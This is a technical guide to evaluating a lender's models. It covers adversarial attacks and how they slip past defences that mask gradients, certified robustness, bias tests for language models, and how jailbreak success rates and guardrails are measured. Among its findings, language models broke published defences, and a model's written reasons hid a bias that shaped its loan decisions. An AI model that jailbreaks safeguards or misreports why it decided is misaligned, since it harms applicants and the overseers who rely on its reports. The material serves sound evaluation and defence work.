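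An attacker who sees only the lender's decisions can start from an application that the lender would approve and gradually move its answers towards the true ones while keeping it approved. ART's HopSkipJump attack uses this method, searching along the model's decision boundary, and it works on tree models because it needs only their predictions. The threat model should limit the number of queries, since an applicant can't submit 5,000 forms, though a dishonest broker might submit hundreds.

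### What the libraries and the leaderboard provide

Foolbox and ART supply attacks as separate functions, and the user chooses the attack, the budget and the number of steps. Foolbox accepts several budgets at once, so one call can produce several points on the accuracy curve. RobustBench fixes these choices so that its scores are comparable. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. Tree-based models have zero gradients, so a tree-based loan model would not qualify even if RobustBench covered lending.

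Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the highest AutoAttack score on each of four leaderboards. All four belong to MeanSparse, a method that filters small variations out of a trained network's internal features. RobustBench's own list of downloadable models gives MeanSparse lower scores:

| Images and budget | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, RobustBench's list | Best model in that list |
|---|---|---|---|
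| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The lower figures probably come from stronger attacks, since RobustBench also records the worst result from any attack. If so, MeanSparse doesn't lead on any of the four. The newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024. Ordinary models score 0% on every leaderboard that includes one.

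Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Bunzel studied 186 models and, for 90 of them, found the published accuracy of exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. The robust versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the leaderboard.

Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. In RobustBench's ImageNet list, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while a robust ResNet-50 has 64.02% and 34.96%. If every mistake is equally harmful, the robust version does better overall only when attackers alter more than about 26% of the images.

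### Certified robustness

An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, but a certificate proves that no change to a particular input within a stated radius alters the model's answer. For the linear fraud model, the radius is 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086, because no smaller L∞ change can bring the score to zero.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is impractical for large neural networks. Attacks give an upper limit on it, and certificates give a lower limit. If a model correctly classifies 60% of inputs under every attack tried, and the tester can certify 40%, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

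Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible inputs through the network and computes a range of possible outputs. The computed range can be much too wide. Suppose a score is 0.1 + *h*₁ − *h*₂, where both internal values equal the same input, which can vary from −0.1 to 0.1. The score is always 0.1, so the model never changes its answer. But the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent and computes a lowest score of −0.1, so it can't certify the model. Developers can train a network to have tighter ranges, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

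Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*, the certified L2 radius is:

Radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. When σ is 0.25, as in Jung and Szyller's tests, and *p* is 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

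The main drawback is the computing time, because the tester has to estimate *p* by running the model repeatedly. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the tester can still be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.95. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no guarantee if the lender deploys the original model.

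Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample within the radius disproves a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 60% allows for failures. Certificates also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Budgets for tables of personal data

Image attacks can change every pixel value independently, but the values in a loan application must follow rules. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, and the model also uses her debt-to-income ratio, 0.40. An attack with an L∞ budget might raise her income to €33,000 and lower the ratio to 0.30. With the same debt, her actual ratio would be 0.36, so no applicant could have that record. The attack might also give her 1.6 missed payments, or list her as living 90% in one region and 10% in another.

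A successful attack that uses such a record makes the model look weaker than it is. A small perturbation budget can also make the model look stronger than it is, because it excludes large lies that are easy to tell. Changing "temporary contract" to "permanent contract" takes one tick on the form, but it moves a column from 0 to 1, far beyond a budget of 0.1.

The lender should therefore write down what an applicant could plausibly do to each answer:

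| Feature | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Income | Overstate by up to 10% |
| Debt | Hide up to €2,000, but never go below zero |
| Debt-to-income ratio | None directly; recalculate from income and debt |
| Contract type | Claim a permanent contract |
| Missed payments | None, because a credit agency supplies them |
| Age | None, because the lender checks identity documents |

These limits depend on what the lender checks, so the lender has to revise them if, for example, it starts asking for payslips. An attack can search only among records that meet the limits, or it can correct each record to meet them after every step and test it again.

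If the model is tree-based and few features can be changed, the lender may not need a search. Suppose the model doesn't use the ratio, and the permitted ranges contain five branch points for income and three for debt. This gives six income bands and four debt bands, which make 48 combinations with the two contract types. Testing one record from each combination covers every score the applicant could obtain, so if the model refuses all of them, the lender has proved that none of these lies would work.

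### Ordinary changes in the data

An attacker looks for the worst change to each input. A recession, a redesigned form or a faulty scanner also changes inputs, but these changes are not chosen to make the model fail. The suitable measure for such ordinary changes is average accuracy on data that contain them, such as applications from a recession year. The image leaderboards similarly average accuracy over the types and severities of fog, blur and other corruptions.

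Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary image changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained to resist L∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all corruptions. One L∞-trained model scored 82.82% across them, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary model, though the L∞-trained model had also learned from extra images.

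## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can rerun the altered input and see the wrong answer. When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the tester may have used an unsuitable attack, too few steps or faulty code. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

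### Gradient masking

Many defences have looked strong because they made failures harder to find without removing them. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer lead an attack towards inputs that fool it.

The linear fraud model from the last section, for example, flags any application that scores above zero, and an attacker who may change each feature by 0.1 can lower a score of 0.3 to −0.05. If the lender starts rounding every score to two decimal places, a tiny change to a feature usually leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The tester records no successful attacks. But the attacker's original three changes still lower the score to −0.05, so the fraudulent application passes.

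Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences cause this problem and developed an attack technique for each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines them as follows, with the usual remedy added in the last column:

| Type | Cause | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable gradient, such as rounding | Calculate the gradient as if the step were absent |
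| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the network or the input | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | A network that runs repeatedly on its own output | Rewrite the calculation to avoid the long loop |

Gradients vanish in a loop when each round multiplies them by a factor less than one. If each of ten rounds shrinks the gradient to a tenth, only a ten-billionth of it reaches the input, and rounding errors can be larger than that.

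Athalye and his colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had said these defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye's team broke six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the developers of those defences had known about the problem and had tried to design attacks against their own work.

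Masking can also happen by accident. Talluri describes research showing that TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. Another case is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once testers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough of its random behaviour.

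The number of samples matters because an attacker may be able to try more than once. Suppose each altered image fools a randomised model on 30% of attempts. A tester who runs each image once will record about 70% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

According to Talluri, AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, gave lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for all but one of more than 50 models, often by over 10 percentage points. But AutoAttack can still miss failures, and a later attack did better on 16 of 20 defended models. The later attack targeted models in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and leads the search in a poor direction.

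### The same attack in different libraries

An attack can also fail because of its implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks. The code came from the attacks' inventors and from six libraries, including Foolbox, CleverHans and ART. The comparison used default settings wherever possible, so that misconfigured attacks would not bias the results.

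The targets were nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including one undefended model for each dataset. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A simple attack uses two passes per step, one to compute the output and one to compute the gradient, so it could take about 1,000 steps.

For every image, the researchers recorded the smallest change with which each attack fooled the model. The smallest change found by any attack became the best known result. They then compared each attack's curve of robust accuracy with the curve for the best known results:

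Optimality = (*A* × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (*A* × ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

Here *A* is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

For the ten applications in the last section, clean accuracy was 0.8 and the largest of the smallest successful changes was 0.30, so *A* × ε₀ is 0.24. The area under the best curve is 0.098. An attack that always needed twice the smallest change would have an area of 0.156 and score (0.24 − 0.156) / (0.24 − 0.098), or 59%. One that always needed four times the smallest change would score 30%.

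APGD, the attack with the automatic step size, showed how much the code can matter:

| Test of APGD | Inventors' code | Another library |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% | 26% (ART) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% (ART) |
| ImageNet, L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% (AdvLib) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 39.1% | 97% (AdvLib) |

#### Why the scores differed

ART's low scores come from restarts. APGD works at a fixed budget, so the researchers had to run it at a series of budgets to find the smallest successful change. They allowed ten runs of about 200 passes each. ART starts the attack five times by default, while the inventors' code starts it once. A run that fails on all five starts can use 1,000 passes, so two such runs exhaust the total allowance before the search reaches the smaller budgets. Under L1, ART's version still fooled the models on 98.8% of images when changes of any size counted, but the changes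 it found were much larger than necessary.

A lender with no limit on passes should therefore not conclude that ART's APGD is a weak attack. If the lender runs it only at the budget in its threat model and lets all five starts finish, it avoids the search that caused the low score, and the extra starts give the attack more chances to succeed. The benchmark does show that ART's defaults are a poor choice for someone who has little computing time and wants to find the smallest successful change.

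The ImageNet gap is more worrying. The inventors' code used cross-entropy as its default loss, while AdvLib used DLR, which was designed for very confident models. More passes may not close this gap, because an attack with a useless gradient can run for a long time without making progress. The two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so a team that had tested its settings only there would have missed the problem.

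Cinà and colleagues published the conference version of AttackBench in April 2025, and library versions have changed since. Anyone running these attacks now should check the current number of restarts and default loss, because the old gaps may no longer exist.

#### Errors in the code

The researchers also reported five programming faults, four of which made an attack crash. The inventors' code for one attack crashed when its starting points failed to fool the model, and Foolbox's FMN attack crashed under L0. TorchAttacks, another library, had two such faults, one triggered by certain labels and one by a missing case for L1. The fifth fault was in ART, whose JSMA attack could target only a chosen wrong class, with no option to accept any wrong answer.

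An attack that fails silently is more dangerous than one that crashes, because testers notice crashes. AttackBench's detailed results contain an example. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made a single pass per image and never calculated a gradient, so it left the images unchanged. Its "success rate" of 5.2% on the CIFAR-10 model was the share of images that the model already misclassified. A tester who trusted this result would have reported 94.8% robust accuracy for a model with no defence. The fault may lie in the library or in the way the benchmark called it.

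The same case exposes a problem with the benchmark. The formula should give zero to an attack that changes nothing, but AttackBench lists this one at 56% to 71%, so its rankings are safest to use alongside the raw success rates and pass counts.

One of the five CIFAR-10 models masks its gradients by design, which affects some attacks much more than others. Under L∞, APGD scored 99.0% on the undefended model and 93.2% on the masked one. FAB, another of AutoAttack's four components, scored 97.7% on the undefended model but only 0.8% on the masked one. A tester who chose FAB would have thought the masked model far more robust than it is.

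No implementation reached 100% on average across the models, so a combination of attacks finds more failures than any single one. In a later summary for practitioners, Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on off-the-shelf attacks without validating them, especially for safety-critical systems or regulatory evidence.

### The DEEPSEC critique

An error in a shared evaluation platform affects all its users' comparisons. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a platform for testing 16 attacks against 13 defences, found that combining several defences does not improve protection overall.

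In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that the platform's errors made its conclusions invalid. DEEPSEC created its altered images by attacking undefended models, then tried the same images on the defended ones. This tests a defence only against attackers who don't know that it exists. Some of the attack and defence code was also wrong, and Carlini found that it performed worse than existing implementations by a factor of two. He also criticised the statistics, including the failure to report how much results varied.

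DEEPSEC also averaged its results over attacks. Suppose three attacks leave a model with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 10%. The average is 62%, but an attacker who knows about all three will use the third. Even the lowest figure may still overstate robustness if the attacks break different inputs. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 inputs, with no overlap, each gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but only 40 inputs survive both. The tester should therefore count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it.

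### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For the rounded fraud score, the attacker can calculate gradients from the unrounded score, which takes one line of code. Other defences take more thought to attack. Suppose the lender automatically rejects any application whose stated income isn't a whole number of euros. A library attack that produces an income of €33,127.42 will fail every time, so the rule will look like an excellent defence, but an attacker who knows the rule will enter €33,127.

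Each defence is different, so no library can supply ready-made adaptive attacks. Somebody has to read the defence's code, work out why the standard attacks fail and change those attacks accordingly. This job is better given to someone other than the developers, who have a reason to stop once their own attack fails. In 2020, thirteen defences were broken after their developers had tried adaptive attacks on them.

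AI systems can now do some of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave language models the code of published defences and measured how many they could break. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. On the benchmark's 24 simplified defences, written like homework exercises, the two models broke 79% and 75%. Both models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably break more. A lender could reasonably ask an AI agent to attack its defence before paying a specialist, though a failed attack by an agent, like one by a person, would not prove that the defence works.

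### Planting weak points during training

To find weak points that an average hides, Jung and Szyller gave some training images wrong labels, as the last section mentioned. They call these images "canaries", and their full audit has five steps:

1. Train a reference model on the normal data. For each training image, find the wrong class to which the model gives the highest score.
2. Estimate how close a permitted change could bring the image to that class, and select the 1% of images, here 500, that could get closest or go furthest past the boundary.
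3. Give those images the wrong label and train a new model with the defence under test.
4. Keep the images for which the new model has learned the wrong label.
5. Run a 20-step PGD attack that tries to restore the correct label, and record the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

The estimate in the second step is the gap between the two classes' scores minus the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gap's gradients. For the linear fraud model, this would be 0.3 − 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.05, exactly the score the best attack achieves. For a neural network, it is only an approximation.

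The researchers tried this on three kinds of adversarial training, using CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Many canaries needed only a small change. With Madry training, the attack restored 61.13% of the learned canaries at half the usual budget. Jung and Szyller point out that the three methods score similarly on the standard measures but differ widely in the last column.

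The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because each covers a different set of images. The Madry model learned only 337 of its 500 canaries, while the TRADES model learned 490. Out of all 500 canaries, the attack restored 61% for Madry, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES. By this measure, MART has the highest rate instead of Madry, and the differences between the models are much smaller.

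The researchers also ran a control test, matching each canary with a similar training image whose label they left alone. The Madry model misclassified 119 of these 500 images as the runner-up class, and the attack restored the correct label for 118 of them, or 99%. Wrong answers of this kind seem easy to reverse whether or not anyone planted them. The audit therefore shows that the model has fragile wrong answers, but not that its correct answers, which attackers usually want to change, are equally fragile.

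The results for certified defences are easier to interpret. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, so an average over the test data did not show that some images had almost no guarantee. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, so the audit found no false certificates.

The lender's main obstacle is that the audit requires retraining. The audited model has learned deliberate errors, so the lender can't release it and has to assume that the real model behaves similarly. With Madry training, planting 1% canaries coincided with a fall in clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16%. The audit is also impossible for a model the lender bought ready-made. Planting and testing 500 canaries takes about a minute on top of training, but the reference model needs an additional training run. A 20-step attack may also miss canaries that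 a stronger one would restore. The method seems most useful to a developer who is choosing between training methods and can train each one several times.

### A procedure for accepting a result

Testers have often relied on five signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack that uses only the model's outputs beats one that uses gradients, random search finds failures that the gradient attack missed, a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate, and an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences, particularly those that add random noise, mask gradients without showing these signs. The signs can therefore be grounds for rejecting a result, but their absence doesn't prove that the attack was strong enough.

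With that limit in mind, the lender could require five checks before it accepts a robust accuracy figure:

1. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to zero. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could turn any application into one that the model approves, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. For this check only, the tester should also lift the rules on which answers an applicant can change.
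2. Double the number of steps and restarts until the result stops changing. This detects an attack that stopped too early, but a zero gradient remains zero after a million steps.
3. Run an output-only attack on the same inputs at the same budget. If it breaks inputs that the gradient attack couldn't, the gradients are probably misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of masking, and notes that a defence can combine some masking with some real improvement.
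4. Repeat the attack with a second implementation, using the same loss, steps and restarts. The tester should confirm that the second library has its own code and doesn't simply call the first.
5. Ask someone who didn't build the defence to design an adaptive attack, and keep a record of what they tried and how long they spent.

The checks can give conflicting results. Suppose the lender replaces its linear fraud model with a neural network that partly masks its gradients, and tests it on 200 fraudulent applications that the model correctly flags. The figures are invented:

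| Test | Applications still flagged |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, budget 0.1 | 184 (92%) |
| PGD with unlimited changes | 0 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, budget 0.1 | 183 |
| PGD from a second library, budget 0.1 | 184 |
| Applications that survive both PGD and an output-only attack, budget 0.1 | 124 (62%) |
| Applications that survive these and an adaptive attack, budget 0.1 | 96 (48%) |

The first, second and fourth checks support the original figure of 92%. The two libraries agree because both follow the same misleading gradient, so their agreement is evidence that the code is correct, not that the attack is strong. The output-only attack reveals the problem, and the adaptive attack shows that it is worse. The lender should report 48% as the most robustness the evidence supports, along with the list of attacks and the effort behind them.

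The effort spent on the fifth check should depend on what a successful attacker would gain. Two days of a specialist's time may be enough for a model that approves small loans if staff review unusual cases. A fraud model that protects large payments needs more time, and the lender should set the amount in advance so that nobody stops the search as soon as the figure looks good. If a model is tree-based and applicants can change only a few answers, the lender can skip all five checks and instead test every combination of answers that could produce a different score.

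## Applying the three checks to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the lender puts loan applications into the prompt, the text the model responds to, and asks for a yes or no. It also uses the model to answer customers' questions in free text. The lender can count the yes-or-no decisions as it would any other model's. A person or program must score the free-text answers before the lender can count them, and the scorer's errors become part of the result.

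### Yes-or-no decisions about people

A language model may answer a yes-or-no question with a paragraph. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which tests mortgage decisions, prevents this by blocking every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The token with the higher score is the decision, and the difference between the two scores measures the model's confidence. A lender can then calculate selection rates, error rates and their intervals in the usual way. The lender should test the configuration it will deploy, because running the paper's 24B model in FP8 changed its fairness verdict.

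The lender can also use counterfactual prompts, which are copies of one application that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Suppose it runs 1,000 pairs, and the model approves 40 applications only under a man's name and 15 only under a woman's, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 such tests. Income can't explain the gap, because both copies state the same income. But swapping names won't reveal discrimination through a proxy such as postcode.

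Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black and white applicants was −0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did find gaps in five of the seven older models they tested. Those five approved loans for women more often than for men, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. The two studies used different models, and Arcuschin's team let the models reason before answering, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran mostly did not.

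The choice of applications may also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field. A model that always approved seven of them and refused the other five would show no gap, even if a name could change its decision in a closer case. The lender should therefore include many borderline applications in its pairs.

Asking a model to rank applicants creates other problems. In the same study, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect. When four copies of an application differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked, usually described the task as a fairness test. They also ranked copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. Mixing applications of different quality hid the test's purpose much better. A lender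 that uses rankings should also mix applications this way and shuffle their order.

### Scoring open text for bias

Many benchmarks avoid the scoring problem by offering fixed answer choices. In BBQ, a widely used one, a prompt might describe a young man and an elderly man in a park, followed by a question about which of them has trouble remembering things. The prompt doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is "unknown". Other prompts include the missing fact, to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer when the fact contradicts it. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the benchmark to Spanish and Catalan, reports accuracy and a bias score separately for the two kinds of question.

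Suppose a model answers 100 questions of the first kind. It answers "unknown" 80 times, the stereotyped person 15 times and the other person 5 times. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its bias score is (15 − 5) / 100, or 0.10. A model that chose each person half the time would have a perfect bias score of zero but also an accuracy of zero, so a tester needs both figures.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. As *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) explains, BBQ's bias score runs from −1 to 1, with zero as neutral. CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates strong bias on BBQ and none on CrowS-Pairs.

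For longer answers, a tester can change a nationality or gender in the prompt and measure whether the tone of the response changes. The tester can also have a second language model, called a judge, rate each response for bias. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with BBQ on the same five models. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second under the judge and third on tone.

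One reason was caution. When a prompt described a British guest as rude and asked who was rude, Llama replied that the question was not answerable, which counts as wrong on BBQ. Such caution tends to score well under the other methods, but they have their own weaknesses. The judge was one of the five models under test. The tone score used the largest gap between any two nationalities, with only ten prompts for each, so chance could have produced a sizeable gap.

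The wording of the prompt also affects a model's answers. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes and found that the answer changed across five equivalent wordings in 17.1% of cases. Some of this is ordinary variation, since asking the identical question three times changed 6.3% of answers, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. The task format had a larger effect on comparisons between models, and changing it reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs.

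The paper's most useful result is about how to choose prompts when each model is limited to 200 responses. Using one prompt template for all of them gave an average error of 10.63 points relative to the full set of templates. Spreading the same number of responses at random across templates and statements cut the error to 1.86 points.

#### Checking the benchmark and the scorer

A scorer can create a gap between groups even when the model treats them identically. For example, if it rates a polite reply at 0.70 when the reply mentions a British customer and 0.60 when the same reply mentions an Iranian one, it will report a gap of 0.10. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score stays the same when only irrelevant surface details change. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the scoring guide also shifted judges'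 scores.

The FairLMs library, introduced in September (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026), can look for such problems before anyone runs the model under test. It has 33 bias metrics and 14 diagnostics for benchmarks and scorers, in four groups. The examples below show what each group might reveal about a test of the lender's customer service.

| Diagnostic group | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
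| Representativeness | Few test questions mention older customers |
| Stereotype leakage | The questions themselves link one nationality with debt |
| Construction bias | The questions about women follow a different template |
| Scoring-instrument behaviour | The scorer rates identical replies differently by nationality |

The tester must specify the groups and the proportions that the benchmark should match. The library checks that it has the data each diagnostic needs and records the settings with the result. AIF360 and Fairlearn can compare labels and predictions between groups but don't audit a benchmark or a text scorer in this way. The paper describes the software but doesn't measure how often its diagnostics catch a misleading benchmark, so a clean result is weak evidence that the benchmark suits the lender's customers.

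### Attributing an answer to the words in the prompt

For a language model, the features are the tokens in the prompt, and the output is usually the log-probability of a token in the answer. The simplest method is occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as masking part of the prompt and measuring the change. Suppose the probability of "refuse" is 0.80, and falls to 0.40 when the software masks "two missed payments". The phrase gets an attribution of ln(0.80 / 0.40), or 0.69. If masking the applicant's income lowers the probability only to 0.76, income gets 0.05. If the model's answer is a letter of 100 tokens, each token has its own set of attributions, and the software has to combine them.

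Integrated gradients also works on tokens, but an empty prompt is a poor baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that this baseline concentrates attribution on the first few tokens, with scores falling roughly exponentially after that. If the lender's prompt begins with the applicant's name, the name could get a high score just because it comes first.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. Testers usually remove the highest-ranked tokens, as they would with tabular features, and then keep only those tokens, which should preserve the answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports these results for integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B:

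| Task | Top tokens removed (lower is better) | Top tokens kept (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 9.92 | 24.49 | 14.57 |
| Reading comprehension | 17.92 | 79.53 | 61.61 |
| Judging film reviews | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |

The attributions for film reviews may have been correct despite the low figure. A review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion, so the model can still identify that opinion without the most important ones. It can also answer some questions from memory, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out.

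Tests of attribution methods can mislead. Some use the attribution scores to decide how much of the prompt to keep. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method with higher average scores may then do well just by keeping more text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text in training. Otherwise, the model's response to a prompt full of gaps may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

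Attribution needs a further adjustment for models that write out intermediate steps, because a fact in the prompt may affect the answer through one of those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced influence through the intermediate text and beat direct attribution in all 40 of its main comparisons, by 11% on average.

#### The model's own reasons

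If the lender asks the model why it refused someone, the reply is more text generated by the same model and may not describe what determined the decision.

Arcuschin's team tested this by changing one fact in an application and checking whether the model's written reasoning cited it. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though each explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

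The researchers tested their method by instructing a model to apply certain biases and hide them. The method caught 85% of these biases. Its main weakness is that another language model writes the altered applications and may change more than the intended fact. The team discarded 42% of its candidate factors for that reason.

A model's written explanation can still suggest what to test. If the explanation includes missed payments, the lender can remove them from the application and run the model again. The lender shouldn't send the explanation to the applicant as the reason for refusal before running this test.

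### Attack success rates for text

A small enough change to an image's pixels leaves the correct answer the same. Text has no comparable measure of a small change, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. When the model makes a yes-or-no decision, the lender can still list the facts an applicant could falsify and test different wordings of them. When the model generates open-ended text, attackers usually want it to comply with a request it should refuse, and they can rewrite the prompt however they like.

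Testers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are not comparable, partly because studies allow different numbers of attempts. One study reported a rate of 89% for a method that used 392 responses per request and 31% for a rival that used one. An attack that works 1% of the time on each try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

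Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply without any clever attack. An earlier study found that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of a set of 160 "harmful" requests when asked once. Chouldechova and her co-authors made each request up to 50 times at a high randomness setting, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were harmless, so complying with them is not a safety failure.

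#### Errors by the judge

Another model usually decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, where a positive is an attack the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The first system looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems.

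A tester who has people label a sample of responses can estimate both error rates and solve for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.50.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of claimed successes that are real. In the example, precision is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the corrected rate is 45%. This is below the true 50% because the correction ignores successes that the judge missed. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack generated many responses, which gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

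For that study, people checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same responses. The selection left out obvious refusals, so judges would do better on a typical set of responses. But a success rate depends on the responses that a judge marks as harmful. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

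#### Whose refusals a guardrail gets credit for

Many companies put a guardrail in front of a language model, a separate program that blocks harmful requests. The model may also refuse requests by itself, and a success rate combines the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them in August by counting the guardrail's fixed refusal message. They tested one text guardrail with two models, using 100 prompts in each setting:

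| What the guardrail read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

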